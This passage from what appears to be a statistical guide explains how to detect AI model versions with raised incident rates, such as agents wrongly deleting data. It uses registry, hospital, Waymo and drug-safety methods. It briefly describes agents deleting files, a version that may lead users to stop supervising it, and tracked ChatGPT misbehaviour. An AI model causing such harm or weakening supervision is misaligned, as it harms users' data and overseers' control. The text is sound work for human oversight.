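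The NJR's phrase "allowing for confidence intervals" is less precise. If it means that the whole 95% interval must lie above twice the group's rate, it is much stricter than Australia's rule. D's 19 incidents give a ratio with an interval from 1.1 to 3.0. With ten incidents expected, a version would need 30 before the lower end exceeded 2, whereas 21 would be enough under Australia's rule.

#### What each threshold protects against

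A significance threshold guards against flags caused by chance, which mostly affect versions with few sessions. Suppose a version has 20,000 sessions and one wrongful deletion. Its expected count is 0.1, so its ratio of observed to expected deletions is 10, but an ordinary version with the same number of sessions would have at least one wrongful deletion 9.5% of the time.

A size threshold guards against flagging differences too small to matter, a problem mostly for versions with many sessions. A version with 100 million sessions would have an expected count of 500 incidents. If it had 550, its *p*-value would be less than 0.02, but its rate would be only 10% above normal. A slightly different mix of customers could easily cause that difference.

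Requiring both thresholds doesn't prevent every false flag. A single deletion in a version's first 10,000 sessions gives a ratio of 20 and a *p*-value of 0.049, which would satisfy Australia's rule. With many new versions, some would probably have such a deletion by chance. A company could avoid these flags by requiring at least three incidents before flagging a version.

Registries require a minimum number of operations before they publish results for an implant, for a similar purpose. The minimum is 2,500 in the NJR, 500 in Australia and 50 in Switzerland, according to de Steiger and colleagues. Arias-de la Torre, Domingo and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of the effectiveness of hip and knee implant models*, planned to start with a minimum of ten implants in Catalonia. For AI, a minimum number of incidents is more useful than a minimum number of sessions, because 100,000 sessions may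 be enough to measure a common failure but too few to measure a rare one.

A size threshold also misses versions whose true rate is close to it. Suppose a version's true rate is exactly twice normal and its expected count at the normal rate is 10. It will reach the 21 incidents required for a flag in Australia only 44% of the time. More data would not help much, because its measured ratio would still be below 2 about half the time. A company that wants to detect most versions with double the normal rate must therefore set a lower threshold, perhaps 1.5, and accept more investigations.

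A threshold of twice the normal rate has identified some dangerous implants. Australia's registry first identified problems with the ASR hip resurfacing system in 2007, and the manufacturer withdrew it worldwide in 2010. But rate comparisons do not find every problem. Hoogervorst and colleagues looked at 47 knee implants that registries had identified as outliers or that had official safety notices. Of these, 26 were outliers with notices, 12 had only notices and nine were only outliers. The registries did not necessarily overlook 12 bad implants, since notices also cover matters such as packaging. Similarly, a count of deletions would miss an AI model version that leaks passwords.

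### Comparing many versions at once

If the company tests six ordinary versions at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false flag is up to 26%. If it tests each version for ten kinds of incident, it makes 60 comparisons. The chance is then up to 95%, and the company should expect about three false flags.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With six versions, the limit is 0.05 / 6 = 0.0083, so D's *p*-value of 0.0072 is significant. With 60 versions, the limit falls to 0.05 / 60 = 0.00083, and the same *p*-value is no longer significant. The evidence about D is the same in both cases, but one result as extreme as D's would not be surprising among 60 ordinary versions.

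The correction keeps the chance of even one false flag at or below 5%, which is a demanding standard when a flag only starts an investigation. Pavlou and colleagues warn that with many hospitals or surgeons the correction may be too conservative, because it makes real outliers harder to detect. They suggest controlling the *false discovery rate*, the average share of flags that are false.

The usual procedure, which Benjamini and Hochberg introduced in 1995, ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest. With *m* tests and a target of 5%, it finds the largest rank *k* for which

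*p*(*k*) ≤ (*k* / *m*) × 0.05

and flags that version and all those ranked before it. With the six invented versions, D is first and its limit is 0.0083. E is second, with a *p*-value of 0.11 against a limit of 0.017, and none of the others qualifies either. The procedure therefore flags only D.

With 60 versions, D would qualify if it ranked ninth, because the limit would then be 9/60 × 0.05 = 0.0075. If all 60 were ordinary, chance would produce about 0.4 results as extreme as D's. If nine versions have results that extreme, most of them probably do have abnormal incident rates.

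Without a correction for the number of versions tested, false flags can outnumber real ones even when each test works well. Suppose 100 versions would each be expected to have 10 incidents at the normal rate, but five have double that rate. A test at the 5% level flags any version with 16 or more incidents. On average, it flags 4.2 of the five bad versions and 4.6 of the 95 ordinary ones. A company with enough staff to investigate nine versions might accept that many false flags, but the flags alone would be a poor basis for withdrawing all nine.

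### Pulling small versions towards the average

Ranking versions by incident ratio puts E above D, although E's ratio is based on five incidents. Shrinkage estimates correct for this by pulling each ratio towards the group average, more strongly for versions with less data.

The method starts with an assumption about how much true ratios vary between versions, ideally based on earlier ones. A convenient choice is a gamma distribution, which covers only positive values. With shape 4 and rate 4, it has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and puts 95% of versions between about 0.3 and 2.2 times the average. Combining it with a Poisson count gives

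shrunken ratio = (*O* + 4) / (μ + 4)

This is the same as adding four to each version's incident count and four to its expected count. D's ratio becomes 23 / 14 = 1.64 and E's becomes 9 / 6.5 = 1.38, so D now ranks first. F rises from 0 to 0.89, and A stays at 1.00.

The same model gives the probability that a version's true ratio exceeds a chosen value. Jones and Spiegelhalter, in *The Identification of “Unusual” Health-Care Providers From a Hierarchical Model*, object to the common practice of flagging a hospital because it is very probably above average. If hospitals ordinarily differ, about half should be above average, and a large enough hospital will be flagged even if it is only trivially above average. It makes more sense to calculate the probability of exceeding a level that matters. The probability that the true ratio exceeds 1.5 is about 64% for D and 36% for E.

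Jones and Spiegelhalter also distinguish extremes, which are at the high end of the normal range, from outliers, which are too high to belong to it. If true ratios vary as the gamma distribution assumes, a version with D's exposure would have 19 or more incidents about 9% of the time. D may therefore be among the worse versions without being an outlier. Almost no version would count as an outlier if the distribution were implausibly wide, so whether to investigate D depends on whether the company regards such large differences between its versions as acceptable.

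Shrinkage can hide a dangerous new version, because it pulls the estimated incident rate of a version with little usage data toward the average, even when the true rate is high. It is better suited to ranking versions for investigation than to declaring them safe.

### When incidents are not independent

The probabilities so far assume that incidents are independent, so they can be misleading when incidents come in clusters, such as when one customer's faulty script causes several deletions. AI agents that work together might also produce clusters by copying each other's mistakes.

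If wrongful deletions always came in pairs, an expected count of 10 would mean five pairs on average, and the variance of the count would be 20 instead of 10. Analysts can allow for such overdispersion by multiplying the Poisson variance by a factor φ (phi):

*z* = (*O* − μ) / √(φμ)

The *z*-score is the number of standard deviations between the observed and expected counts. D's *z*-score is 9 / √10 = 2.8 with φ = 1 and 9 / √20 = 2.0 with φ = 2. The second value is only just beyond the 95% limit of 1.96.

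The *z*-score is an approximation. The negative binomial distribution can have a larger variance than the Poisson. If the variance is doubled, it gives a *p*-value of 0.044 for D, which is above the Bonferroni limit for six versions.

Real data can vary much more than this. Pavlou and colleagues analysed deaths after 97,173 heart operations at 41 hospitals in England and Wales. Even after they adjusted for each patient's risk, φ was 4.39. The correction reduced the number of apparent outliers from several hospitals to two, one with unusually high mortality and one with unusually low mortality. If φ were as large for wrongful deletions, D's *z*-score would be 1.4, well within the limits.

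One way to estimate φ is to average the squared *z*-scores of all the versions. For the six invented versions the average is 1.9, which would suggest that the counts vary almost twice as much as they should, but D contributes most of the total. Without D the average is 0.7, which is no sign of overdispersion. Including D in the estimate therefore makes D look less abnormal, as including it in the peer group's rate did. Pavlou and colleagues mention that analysts can instead use methods that reduce the influence of extreme values, or choose a fixed amount of tolerated variation from past data and publish it beforehand. With only six versions, past data are probably the better guide.

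Multiplying the variance has another limitation. However large φ is, the limits for a very large version become so narrow that trivial differences cross them. A random-effects model instead assumes that true rates differ somewhat between ordinary versions. On a logarithmic scale, it adds a fixed variance τ² (tau squared) to the chance variance of about 1/μ. For the earlier version with 550 incidents against 500 expected, the *z*-score on this scale is about 2.1 if only chance variance is included. It falls to 0.5 if τ is 0.2, which means that ordinary versions typically differ from the average by about 20%.

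The choice of statistical model can change which cases are identified as outliers. Pavlou and colleagues applied an overdispersion correction and two random-effects models to the heart-surgery data. The three methods identified three hospitals as outliers in total, but all three agreed on only one. The *z*-scores were very similar across methods, so the disagreements mostly concerned hospitals close to a limit. An AI version close to a limit deserves the same caution whichever side it falls on.

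### What a comparison can miss

The power of a test is the probability that it flags a version that really is worse. It depends mainly on the expected count. The next table shows the power to detect a doubled rate at the 5% level, when the normal rate is 5 per million:

| Sessions | Expected incidents at the normal rate | Incidents needed for a flag | Chance of flagging a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
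| 100,000 | 0.5 | 3 | 8% |
| 500,000 | 2.5 | 6 | 38% |
| 1 million | 5 | 10 | 54% |
| 2 million | 10 | 16 | 84% |
| 4 million | 20 | 29 | 97% |

With ten expected incidents, the test would flag a version with twice the normal rate 84% of the time, but a version with 1.5 times the normal rate only 43% of the time. A stricter test, using the upper 99.8% limit, would flag a doubled rate only 36% of the time. If overdispersion doubles the variance, the company needs roughly twice as many sessions for the same power.

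Even large companies may have too little data on very rare failures. If a failure normally occurs once in 10 million conversations, a company would need 100 million conversations with each version to expect ten cases. It would do better to count a more common near miss, or to investigate every case individually.

If E's rate really is double the normal one, a test at the 5% level had only a 38% chance of detecting it, so the lack of a flag is weak evidence that E is safe. The company could wait for more sessions, but it could also read the five cases now, which would take little time.

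F's count of zero says even less. If its true rate is λ (lambda) incidents per million sessions, the probability of no incidents in 0.1 million sessions is e^(−0.1λ). Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the data:

λ = −ln(0.05) / 0.1 ≈ 3.0 / 0.1 = 30 per million

F's one-sided 95% upper bound is thus six times the peer group's rate. F would need 600,000 sessions without an incident to lower the bound to 5 per million, and 1.2 million to lower it to half that rate. Implant registries also find it hard to prove that an implant is unusually good. Since 2015 the NJR has looked for implants with less than half their group's failure rate, allowing for confidence intervals, and by its 2024 report it had found none.

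Analysts who look only for outliers can also miss persistent differences in large units. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'* (Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues, 2026) studied 759,498 admissions to 88 Dutch intensive care units between 2013 and 2023. It compared each unit's deaths each year with the expected number. Only four of the 877 yearly results were above the upper 99.8% limit, which was widened for overdispersion.

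Mortality differed between units by more than chance could explain even among results within the 95% limits, which would not normally attract attention. For two similar patients at two randomly chosen units, the odds of dying were typically about 13% higher at the one with higher mortality. Some units were near the top of the funnel year after year without ever crossing the wider limits. The study did not investigate the causes, so the differences may not reflect worse care. An AI version could likewise have a somewhat raised incident rate every quarter and never be flagged.

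## Allowing for differences in use

The tests so far treat every session as equally risky. They set version D's expected rate at 5 wrongful deletions per million sessions because that was the rate for the other versions, which is fair only if D did the same kind of work. A version's *use mix* is the proportions of different tasks, users and settings in its exposure. Use mixes often differ between versions because customers choose which version to use and for what.

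People tend to use stronger models for harder tasks. Anthropic (2026) found that users of its Claude.ai service chose Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, for 34% of software developers' tasks but only 12% of tutors' tasks. People also tend to supervise harder tasks less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that a person was involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones.

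Early adopters may also work differently from later users. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. If experienced users switch to a new version first, a larger share of its early sessions will run this way. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so a log that recorded only the approval setting would understate how much they supervised it.

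Safeguards can depend on the customer's plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automatic check on risky actions would become the default for individual and team plans in August, while Enterprise customers still had to turn it on. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious unintended harm more than twice as often under manual approval as under the automatic check. But users had chosen the mode themselves, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

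### Version D's expected count, adjusted

Suppose the invented company can divide its sessions into attended ones, in which a user watches the agent, and unattended ones. The peer group has 2 wrongful deletions per million attended sessions and 12 per million unattended ones. Its sessions are 70% attended, which gives the familiar overall rate:

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5 per million

Only 40% of D's sessions are attended. Its expected count is therefore 16, not 10:

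| Setting | D's sessions (millions) | Peer group's rate per million | Expected incidents | D's incidents | Incident ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Unattended | 1.2 | 12 | 14.4 | 17 | 1.18 |
| Both | 2.0 | | 16.0 | 19 | 1.19 |

Adjusting for differences in use lowers D's incident ratio from 1.9 to 1.19. A version with an ordinary incident rate and D's mix of uses would have 19 or more incidents about 26% of the time, compared with 0.7% before the adjustment. This removes most of the evidence against D, but D's incident rate could still be higher than normal, because the 95% interval for its ratio runs from 0.7 to 1.9.

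The result also depends on the log being accurate. If the log had wrongly marked 200,000 of D's attended sessions as unattended, the correct expected count would be 14, the ratio 1.36 and the probability about 12%.

### Stratification and standardisation

*Stratification* means dividing sessions into groups with similar risk and comparing versions within each group. It can reveal a version that is worse in only one setting. For example, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a US road-safety institute, compares crash rates by city. Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers overall, but it was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure came from a relatively small sample, and small samples are the usual drawback of stratification. D's attended rate similarly depends on only two incidents.

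*Indirect standardisation* combines the groups into one comparison. The analyst multiplies the version's exposure in each group by the peer group's rate there, adds up the results and divides the observed incidents by the total:

expected count = Σ (version's exposure in group *i* × peer group's rate in group *i*)

The table's figure of 16 comes from this method, which assumes that the groups capture every important difference in risk. If D's unattended sessions mostly involved live databases while those of other versions involved test copies, 16 would still be too low. The peer group also needs enough sessions in every group to give a reliable rate.

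Indirectly standardised ratios compare each version with the peer group, but they can mislead when used to compare two versions with each other. Suppose two more invented versions, G and H, both have 4 incidents per million attended sessions and 12 per million unattended ones, but 90% of G's sessions are attended and only 10% of H's are. G has 4.8 incidents per million sessions against an expected 3.0, a ratio of 1.6. H has 11.2 against an expected 11.0, a ratio of 1.02.

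*Direct standardisation* avoids this by applying each version's own rates to one common mix. If 70% of the sessions in that mix were attended, G and H would both have 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 12 = 6.4 incidents per million. But the method needs a reliable rate for each version in each group, so it suits versions with many incidents.

Researchers at Waymo have standardised human crash rates to match where and when their cars drive. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found in *Do time of day and day of week matter* that human crash rates are highest between midnight and 4 a.m., at two to six times the average, depending on the day and the type of crash. Waymo's cars drive more at night and in dense areas than people do. Human drivers with the same mix of places and hours would have 1.41 to 1.71 times as many crashes per mile as human drivers overall.

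Waymo's rate of crashes with any injury was 82% lower than this adjusted benchmark. Based on the two factors, it would have been only about 69% to 75% lower without the adjustment. The researchers obtained human mileage by hour from a traffic-data company. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) notes that such data are much harder to find than total mileage. An AI company has a similar problem if it logs the total number of sessions but not how many were unattended.

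### Matching similar sessions

Matching compares individual sessions instead of broad groups. For each session with D, the analyst looks for a session with another version that had the same kind of task, permissions, supervision and safeguards. The analyst leaves out sessions without a match. Medical researchers have used matching to monitor a vascular-closure device.

Suppose each of D's 2 million sessions has a match and the matched sessions include 16 incidents. D then accounts for 19 of the 35 incidents in total. If the rates were equal, each incident would be equally likely to come from D or the matched sessions, and D would have 19 or more about 37% of the time. This is higher than the earlier 26% because it also allows for chance in the comparison count of 16.

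Matching within the same customer also removes stable differences between customers that nobody recorded, such as how carefully staff write instructions. It does not help if staff give their riskiest jobs to the newest version.

The closest match comes from sending the same request to two versions. Williams and colleagues did this in their simulations of ChatGPT use. They also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from both its own users and those of GPT-5.2. Among the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, the largest difference in rate between the two sets of conversations was a factor of about 2.5. A change in traffic can therefore more than double the measured rate of one kind of misbehaviour, even when the model stays the same.

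Replaying requests is harder with agents, because a test must not delete real data. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues gave another AI model access to a copy of the original code and had it simulate the tools' responses. When a judge model was shown a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes simulated tests of customer-service agents, warns that replacing tools in this way leaves their side effects untested, so it recommends following simulation with live evaluation.

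### Regression with an exposure offset

Stratification becomes impractical with many factors. Ten kinds of task, three levels of supervision, four safeguard settings and five sizes of customer would make 600 groups, and the invented company has only 147 incidents. Regression can estimate the effect of each factor across all sessions. For the two-setting example, a Poisson regression would be

log(expected incidents) = log(sessions) + *a* + *b* × *U* + *c* × *V*

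where *U* is 1 for unattended sessions and 0 for attended ones, and *V* is 1 for version D and 0 for the others. The term log(sessions) is the *exposure offset*. It has a fixed coefficient of 1, so doubling the sessions doubles the expected incidents.

With sessions counted in millions, fitting this to the invented data gives e^*a* ≈ 2, e^*b* ≈ 6 and e^*c* ≈ 1.19. So attended sessions have about 2 incidents per million, working unattended multiplies the rate by about 6, and using D multiplies it by 1.19. For D's unattended sessions, the model predicts 1.2 × 2 × 6 × 1.19, or about 17 incidents.

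This model assumes that D multiplies the rate by the same factor in both settings. If D were dangerous only when unattended, a single factor would hide that difference, and the analyst would need to add a term for the combination of D and unattended use. Regression also requires overlap in how the models are used. If only D worked on live databases, the data could not separate the risk of D from the risk of live databases, although the software might still report an estimate.

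The result can depend on which factors the analysis allows for. Anthropic used regression to compare users who had joined at least six months earlier with newer ones. The longer-standing users' conversations had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher. The difference fell to about 3 points after the analysis allowed for the task, and rose to about 4 when it also allowed for the model, country and type of use. Even the 4-point difference may partly reflect who stayed, because people who got poor results may have left before the study.

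### Random assignment

Random assignment provides the strongest evidence because, on average, it also balances differences that the company did not record, which standardisation and regression cannot adjust for. The company chooses a pool of sessions that either version could handle, randomly assigns each one to a version, and compares the incidents. Both versions run at the same time, so changes in customers or seasons do not distort the comparison.

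Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour by week and found that it typically varied more within a single ChatGPT model's time in service than it changed from one model to the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of the variation within a single model's time in service.

The company should count each incident under the version it assigned, even if the user later switched. Otherwise, if users abandon D when a job becomes difficult, any later incidents in that job would count against the other version. If one session can affect the next, for example through a script that the agent leaves behind, the company should assign versions by customer instead of by session. This requires more data, because one customer's incidents are often related.

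Random assignment requires many sessions when incidents are rare. With a normal rate of 5 incidents per million sessions, the company would need about 4 million sessions on each version for a roughly 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate at the 5% significance level. The company may also find it hard to justify giving customers a version already under suspicion. It could limit the trial to customers with good backups, but the result might not apply to other customers.

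### When adjusting hides part of the effect

D's mix of uses raises its expected count from 10 to 16, a factor of 1.6, and its actual count is 1.19 times the adjusted figure. Multiplying the two factors gives D's original ratio of 1.9. Whether the 1.6 should count against D depends on why so many of its sessions were unattended.

If customers with unattended jobs chose D, the factor of 1.6 is due to the customers. But D might ask fewer questions than other versions, or sound so confident that people stop watching it. The extra unattended sessions would then be an effect of D, and adjusting for supervision would hide most of the harm D causes. Epidemiologists call this *overadjustment*. In an extreme case, a version could have the normal rate in each setting but cause 60% more deletions by encouraging people to leave it unattended, and its adjusted ratio would still be 1.

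The company can check whether the same customers watched the agent less after switching to D. A randomised trial gives a clearer answer. If 60% of the sessions assigned to D end up unattended, compared with 30% of those assigned to another version, D caused the difference.

The timing of a change can also help show whether it came from the model or from how people use it. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code, meaning stretches of uninterrupted work, nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. They grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users' growing trust and more ambitious projects played a part. But the median turn stayed around 45 seconds, so the trend is weak evidence of how a new version affects ordinary sessions.

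Analysts should generally adjust for conditions that existed before the version could influence them, such as the customer's industry or the job requested. They should be wary of adjusting for what happened afterwards, such as the number of actions the agent took. Whether to adjust for safeguards depends on the question. If D's configuration includes a weaker safeguard, adjusting for it helps to compare the models but removes part of the difference between the configurations customers used. The company could publish both the 1.9 ratio, which reflects how often deletions occurred, and the 1.19 ratio, which reflects how D compared under similar supervision.

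An adjustment can also introduce a new bias. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 28.1% of crashes of driverless cars caused injuries, compared with 65.6% for human-driven cars, but about half of the driverless cars had nobody inside to be hurt. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised their share to 43.8% and removed about 42% of the gap. But the occupied cars were carrying paying passengers and may have driven on different routes, at different times and at different speeds from the empty ones.

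### Pooling Waymo's crashes by city and version

Dividing use by setting, place and version leaves many small groups. *Hierarchical pooling* extends shrinkage, the pull towards the average, to several kinds of group at once, such as cities and versions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) tried this on a deployed AI system, to help insurers set prices for self-driving cars in new cities. It used data on 648 Waymo crashes, regardless of fault, in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026. The data came from reports to NHTSA, which include the software version.

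For city *c*, version *v* and period *t*, the model is

*N* ~ Poisson(λ × *E*)

log λ = β₀ + *x*β + α_*c* + γ_*v* + δ_*cv*

Here *N* is the number of crashes, *E* the miles driven, in millions, and λ the crash rate. β₀ sets the general level, and *x*β adjusts for conditions such as rain, the type of road and the share of driving at night. The other terms are the effects of the city, the version and the combination of the two. Under the model, each set of effects varies around zero with a spread estimated from the data, and that spread determines how strongly the estimates are pooled.

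Jang also calculated simpler *credibility weights*, a standard insurance method, for each city:

pooled rate = *Z* × city's own rate + (1 − *Z*) × overall rate

*Z* = *E* / (*E* + *K*)

*Z* is the weight given to the city's own record. *K* is larger when rates fluctuate more within cities and smaller when true rates differ more between cities. Jang's weights imply a *K* of about 56 million miles, the distance at which a city's own record would get half the weight.

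| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight *Z* | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Austin has the highest crash rate but the fewest miles, so pooling lowers its estimated rate the most. To test whether pooling helped, Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. The models that allowed cities to differ did far better than one that gave every city the same rate. Sharing more information between cities with similar roads did not clearly improve the predictions, and Jang's simulations suggest that it would take about twelve cities to show a benefit.

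The mileage is a weak point. Jang estimated the total of 116 million miles from Waymo's published milestones, then divided it between cities according to their shares of all driving up to December 2025. Those shares were already out of date. Phoenix had 40% of the cumulative miles and Austin had 6%, but Waymo's published totals for December and March show that their shares of the four cities' driving in the first quarter of 2026 were 27% and 11%. If the first quarter's shares had applied throughout, the cities' rates would have ranged from 4.3 to 7.2 instead of 2.9 to 10.2. Much of the apparent difference between cities may therefore come from the estimated mileage.

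The findings about versions are weaker still. The reports contain only three version labels, and one, "5th Generation ADS Version 10", accounts for about 99% of the crashes. The model's average estimates of the version effects imply that this version crashed about 14 to 16 times as often per mile as the other two. But Jang gives no mileage by version and doesn't explain how the model divided each city's miles between versions. If the main version also drove 99% of the miles, it would have crashed about as often per mile as the others.

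Jang acknowledges that the public data on versions are coarse, but treats only the combined effects of city and version as poorly determined. The forecasts for new cities suggest a larger problem. The model's median forecasts for Miami, Boston and Denver are between 0.7 and 1.2 crashes per million miles, although none of the four existing cities had a rate below 2.9. The forecasting formula leaves out the version effect, which for the main version multiplies the rate by about six. Including it would raise the forecasts to between 4 and 7, close to Waymo's actual rates.

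Waymo publishes its miles by location but not by software version. It says it combines releases because splitting the miles would reduce statistical power, and that it evaluates each new release by other methods before deployment. Low power is a good reason not to draw conclusions from each release separately, but a weaker reason not to publish the miles by version. Hierarchical pooling is designed for small groups, but it needs a version's miles to estimate that version's crash rate.

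## Comparing versions when usage is unknown

A regulator may have hundreds of complaints about each version of an AI product and no figures for how much people use it. Drug-safety agencies have long had the same problem. They mainly use *disproportionality analysis* to check whether one side effect makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. An AI regulator could similarly check whether one kind of incident makes up an unusually large share of a version's reports.

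### Three measures of disproportion

Suppose a regulator has 100 complaints about version D and 600 about the other invented versions. The complaints are unchecked, so their number doesn't match the 19 confirmed deletions.

| | Data loss | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version D | *a* = 30 | *b* = 70 | 100 |
| Other versions | *c* = 60 | *d* = 540 | 600 |
| Total | 90 | 610 | *N* = 700 |

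The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) compares the two shares:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = 0.30 / 0.10 = 3.0

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) compares odds, meaning data-loss reports divided by all other reports:

ROR = (*a* / *b*) / (*c* / *d*) = (30 × 540) / (70 × 60) = 3.86

Their 95% intervals are

PRR × e^(±1.96 √(1/*a* − 1/(*a* + *b*) + 1/*c* − 1/(*c* + *d*))) = 2.0 to 4.4

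ROR × e^(±1.96 √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)) = 2.3 to 6.4

Both ratios can be wildly high when there are few reports. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, give the example of a single report where only 0.01 would be expected, which makes the observed count 100 times the expected one. The *information component* (IC), a Bayesian measure, shrinks such results by adding half a report to both counts:

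expected count = (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*) / *N* = 100 × 90 / 700 = 12.9

IC = log₂[(*a* + 0.5) / (expected count + 0.5)] = log₂(30.5 / 13.4) = 1.19

An IC of 0 means no disproportion, and each increase of 1 means a doubling, so D has about 2.3 times as many data-loss reports as expected. The same correction reduces the ratio of 100 to 2.9. D's figure is lower than its PRR mainly because the expected count includes D's own reports. This dilutes the difference, as it did when its peer group's rate included D.

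### The usual thresholds

| Measure | D's value | Lower 95% limit | Usual threshold for a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | 3.0 | 2.0 | PRR of at least 2, chi-squared of at least 4, at least three reports |
| ROR | 3.86 | 2.3 | Lower limit above 1 |
| IC | 1.19 | About 0.6 | Lower limit above 0 |

The chi-squared statistic measures how far the four cells are from the counts that equal shares would produce. A value of 4 corresponds roughly to the 5% significance level. D's value is about 31, so D passes every test in the table.

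The PRR thresholds come from Evans, Waller and Davis, who proposed the measure in 2001. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* calls them established standards, but also applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure because it tests many combinations of drugs and side effects. Other studies use different thresholds. A validation study listed by the European Medicines Agency (EMA) required three reports and a lower PRR limit above 1. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a study of drugs that may cause muscle breakdown, required more than 100 reports, so its threshold would not have flagged D. For the IC, *Cardiovascular Toxicities of Ibrutinib* also required an expected count above 3.

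These methods work only moderately well for drugs. *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (Haguinet, Painter and colleagues, 2025) tested the IC on 69 drugs, using 2,337 side effects from later updates to the drugs' labels. The IC flagged 50% of these side effects. The paper's other results imply that the IC also flagged about 25% of the drug and side effect combinations that the study counted as false.

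Part of the difficulty is that similar side effects have separate codes, such as swelling of the eyelid and swelling around the eye. When Haguinet and colleagues shared information across similar codes, their method found 57% of the side effects, on average five months sooner than the plain IC, but false flags rose to about 32%. A regulator that records "deleted files" and "overwrote files" separately would face the same trade-off. Haguinet and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison across several databases, in which the choice of threshold often mattered more than the choice of measure.

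### Why usage cancels out

The ROR doesn't need exposure because it is a ratio of two ratios:

ROR = (D's data-loss reports per session / other versions' data-loss reports per session) ÷ (D's other reports per session / other versions' other reports per session)

Each version's number of sessions appears in both halves and cancels, as does any tendency of its users to complain more about everything. If D's users reported every problem twice as often, the 30 and the 70 would both double and all the shares would stay the same. A log of deleted files would still distort the result, because it makes users notice data loss in particular.

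Because of the cancellation, the ROR also can't show how often anything goes wrong. In the invented company's case, D had 2 million sessions and the other versions had 25.6 million, which gives D 6.4 times as many data-loss reports per session as the others and 1.7 times as many other reports. If the other versions had had only 4 million sessions, D would have the same rate of data-loss reports as they do and about a quarter as many other reports per session. The ROR is 3.86 in both cases, so it can flag a version for data loss just because that version gets fewer reports of other problems.

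The PRR does not detect a version that is equally worse at everything. If a new version had ten times the normal rate of every kind of report, data loss would still make up 10% of its reports, and the PRR for data loss would be 1. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* states that disproportionality analyses cannot estimate the real risk or establish a cause, and can only suggest hypotheses for better studies.

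### Masking and publicity

A heavily reported problem can hide another, which drug-safety analysts call *masking*. Suppose 400 more users complain that D is too flattering. Data loss then makes up 30 of D's 500 reports, or 6%, and its PRR falls from 3.0 to 0.6, even though users have lost just as much data. Reports about other versions can also cause masking. If D's reports stayed at the original 100 but another version received 200 more data-loss reports, data loss would make up 260 of the other versions' 800 reports, and D's PRR would be 0.9. Analysts can exclude reports about a problem or version and recalculate the PRR, but only if they already suspect it is causing masking.

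Publicity can raise the ratio. If a news story about D prompts 30 more of its users to report lost data, the PRR rises to 4.6 even though the software hasn't changed. A story about coding agents in general distorts the comparison less. If it doubles data-loss reports for every version, the PRR falls to 2.5 but the ROR stays at 3.86. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine, so comparing reports from the same months is safer than comparing a new version with one from years ago.

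### Reports on AI medical devices

Medicine already has official incident reports for individual AI products. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied those in the main device database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 devices. Much of the basic information was missing, more often than for medical devices in general:

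| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The 73% may be too high, since the counts in the paper give 65%.

Two product categories, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 594 reports, or 63%. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the AI reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. That is hard to reconcile with their table, in which the four largest product categories account for 82%.

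The labels on the reports were unreliable too. The database classified 91% of the events as malfunctions and two as deaths, but nothing in either death report indicated that the device was involved. One "injury" followed a heart scan that wrongly found no problem, and the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst. Many of the glucose monitor's "malfunctions" were user errors, and one of those users had used an expired cartridge.

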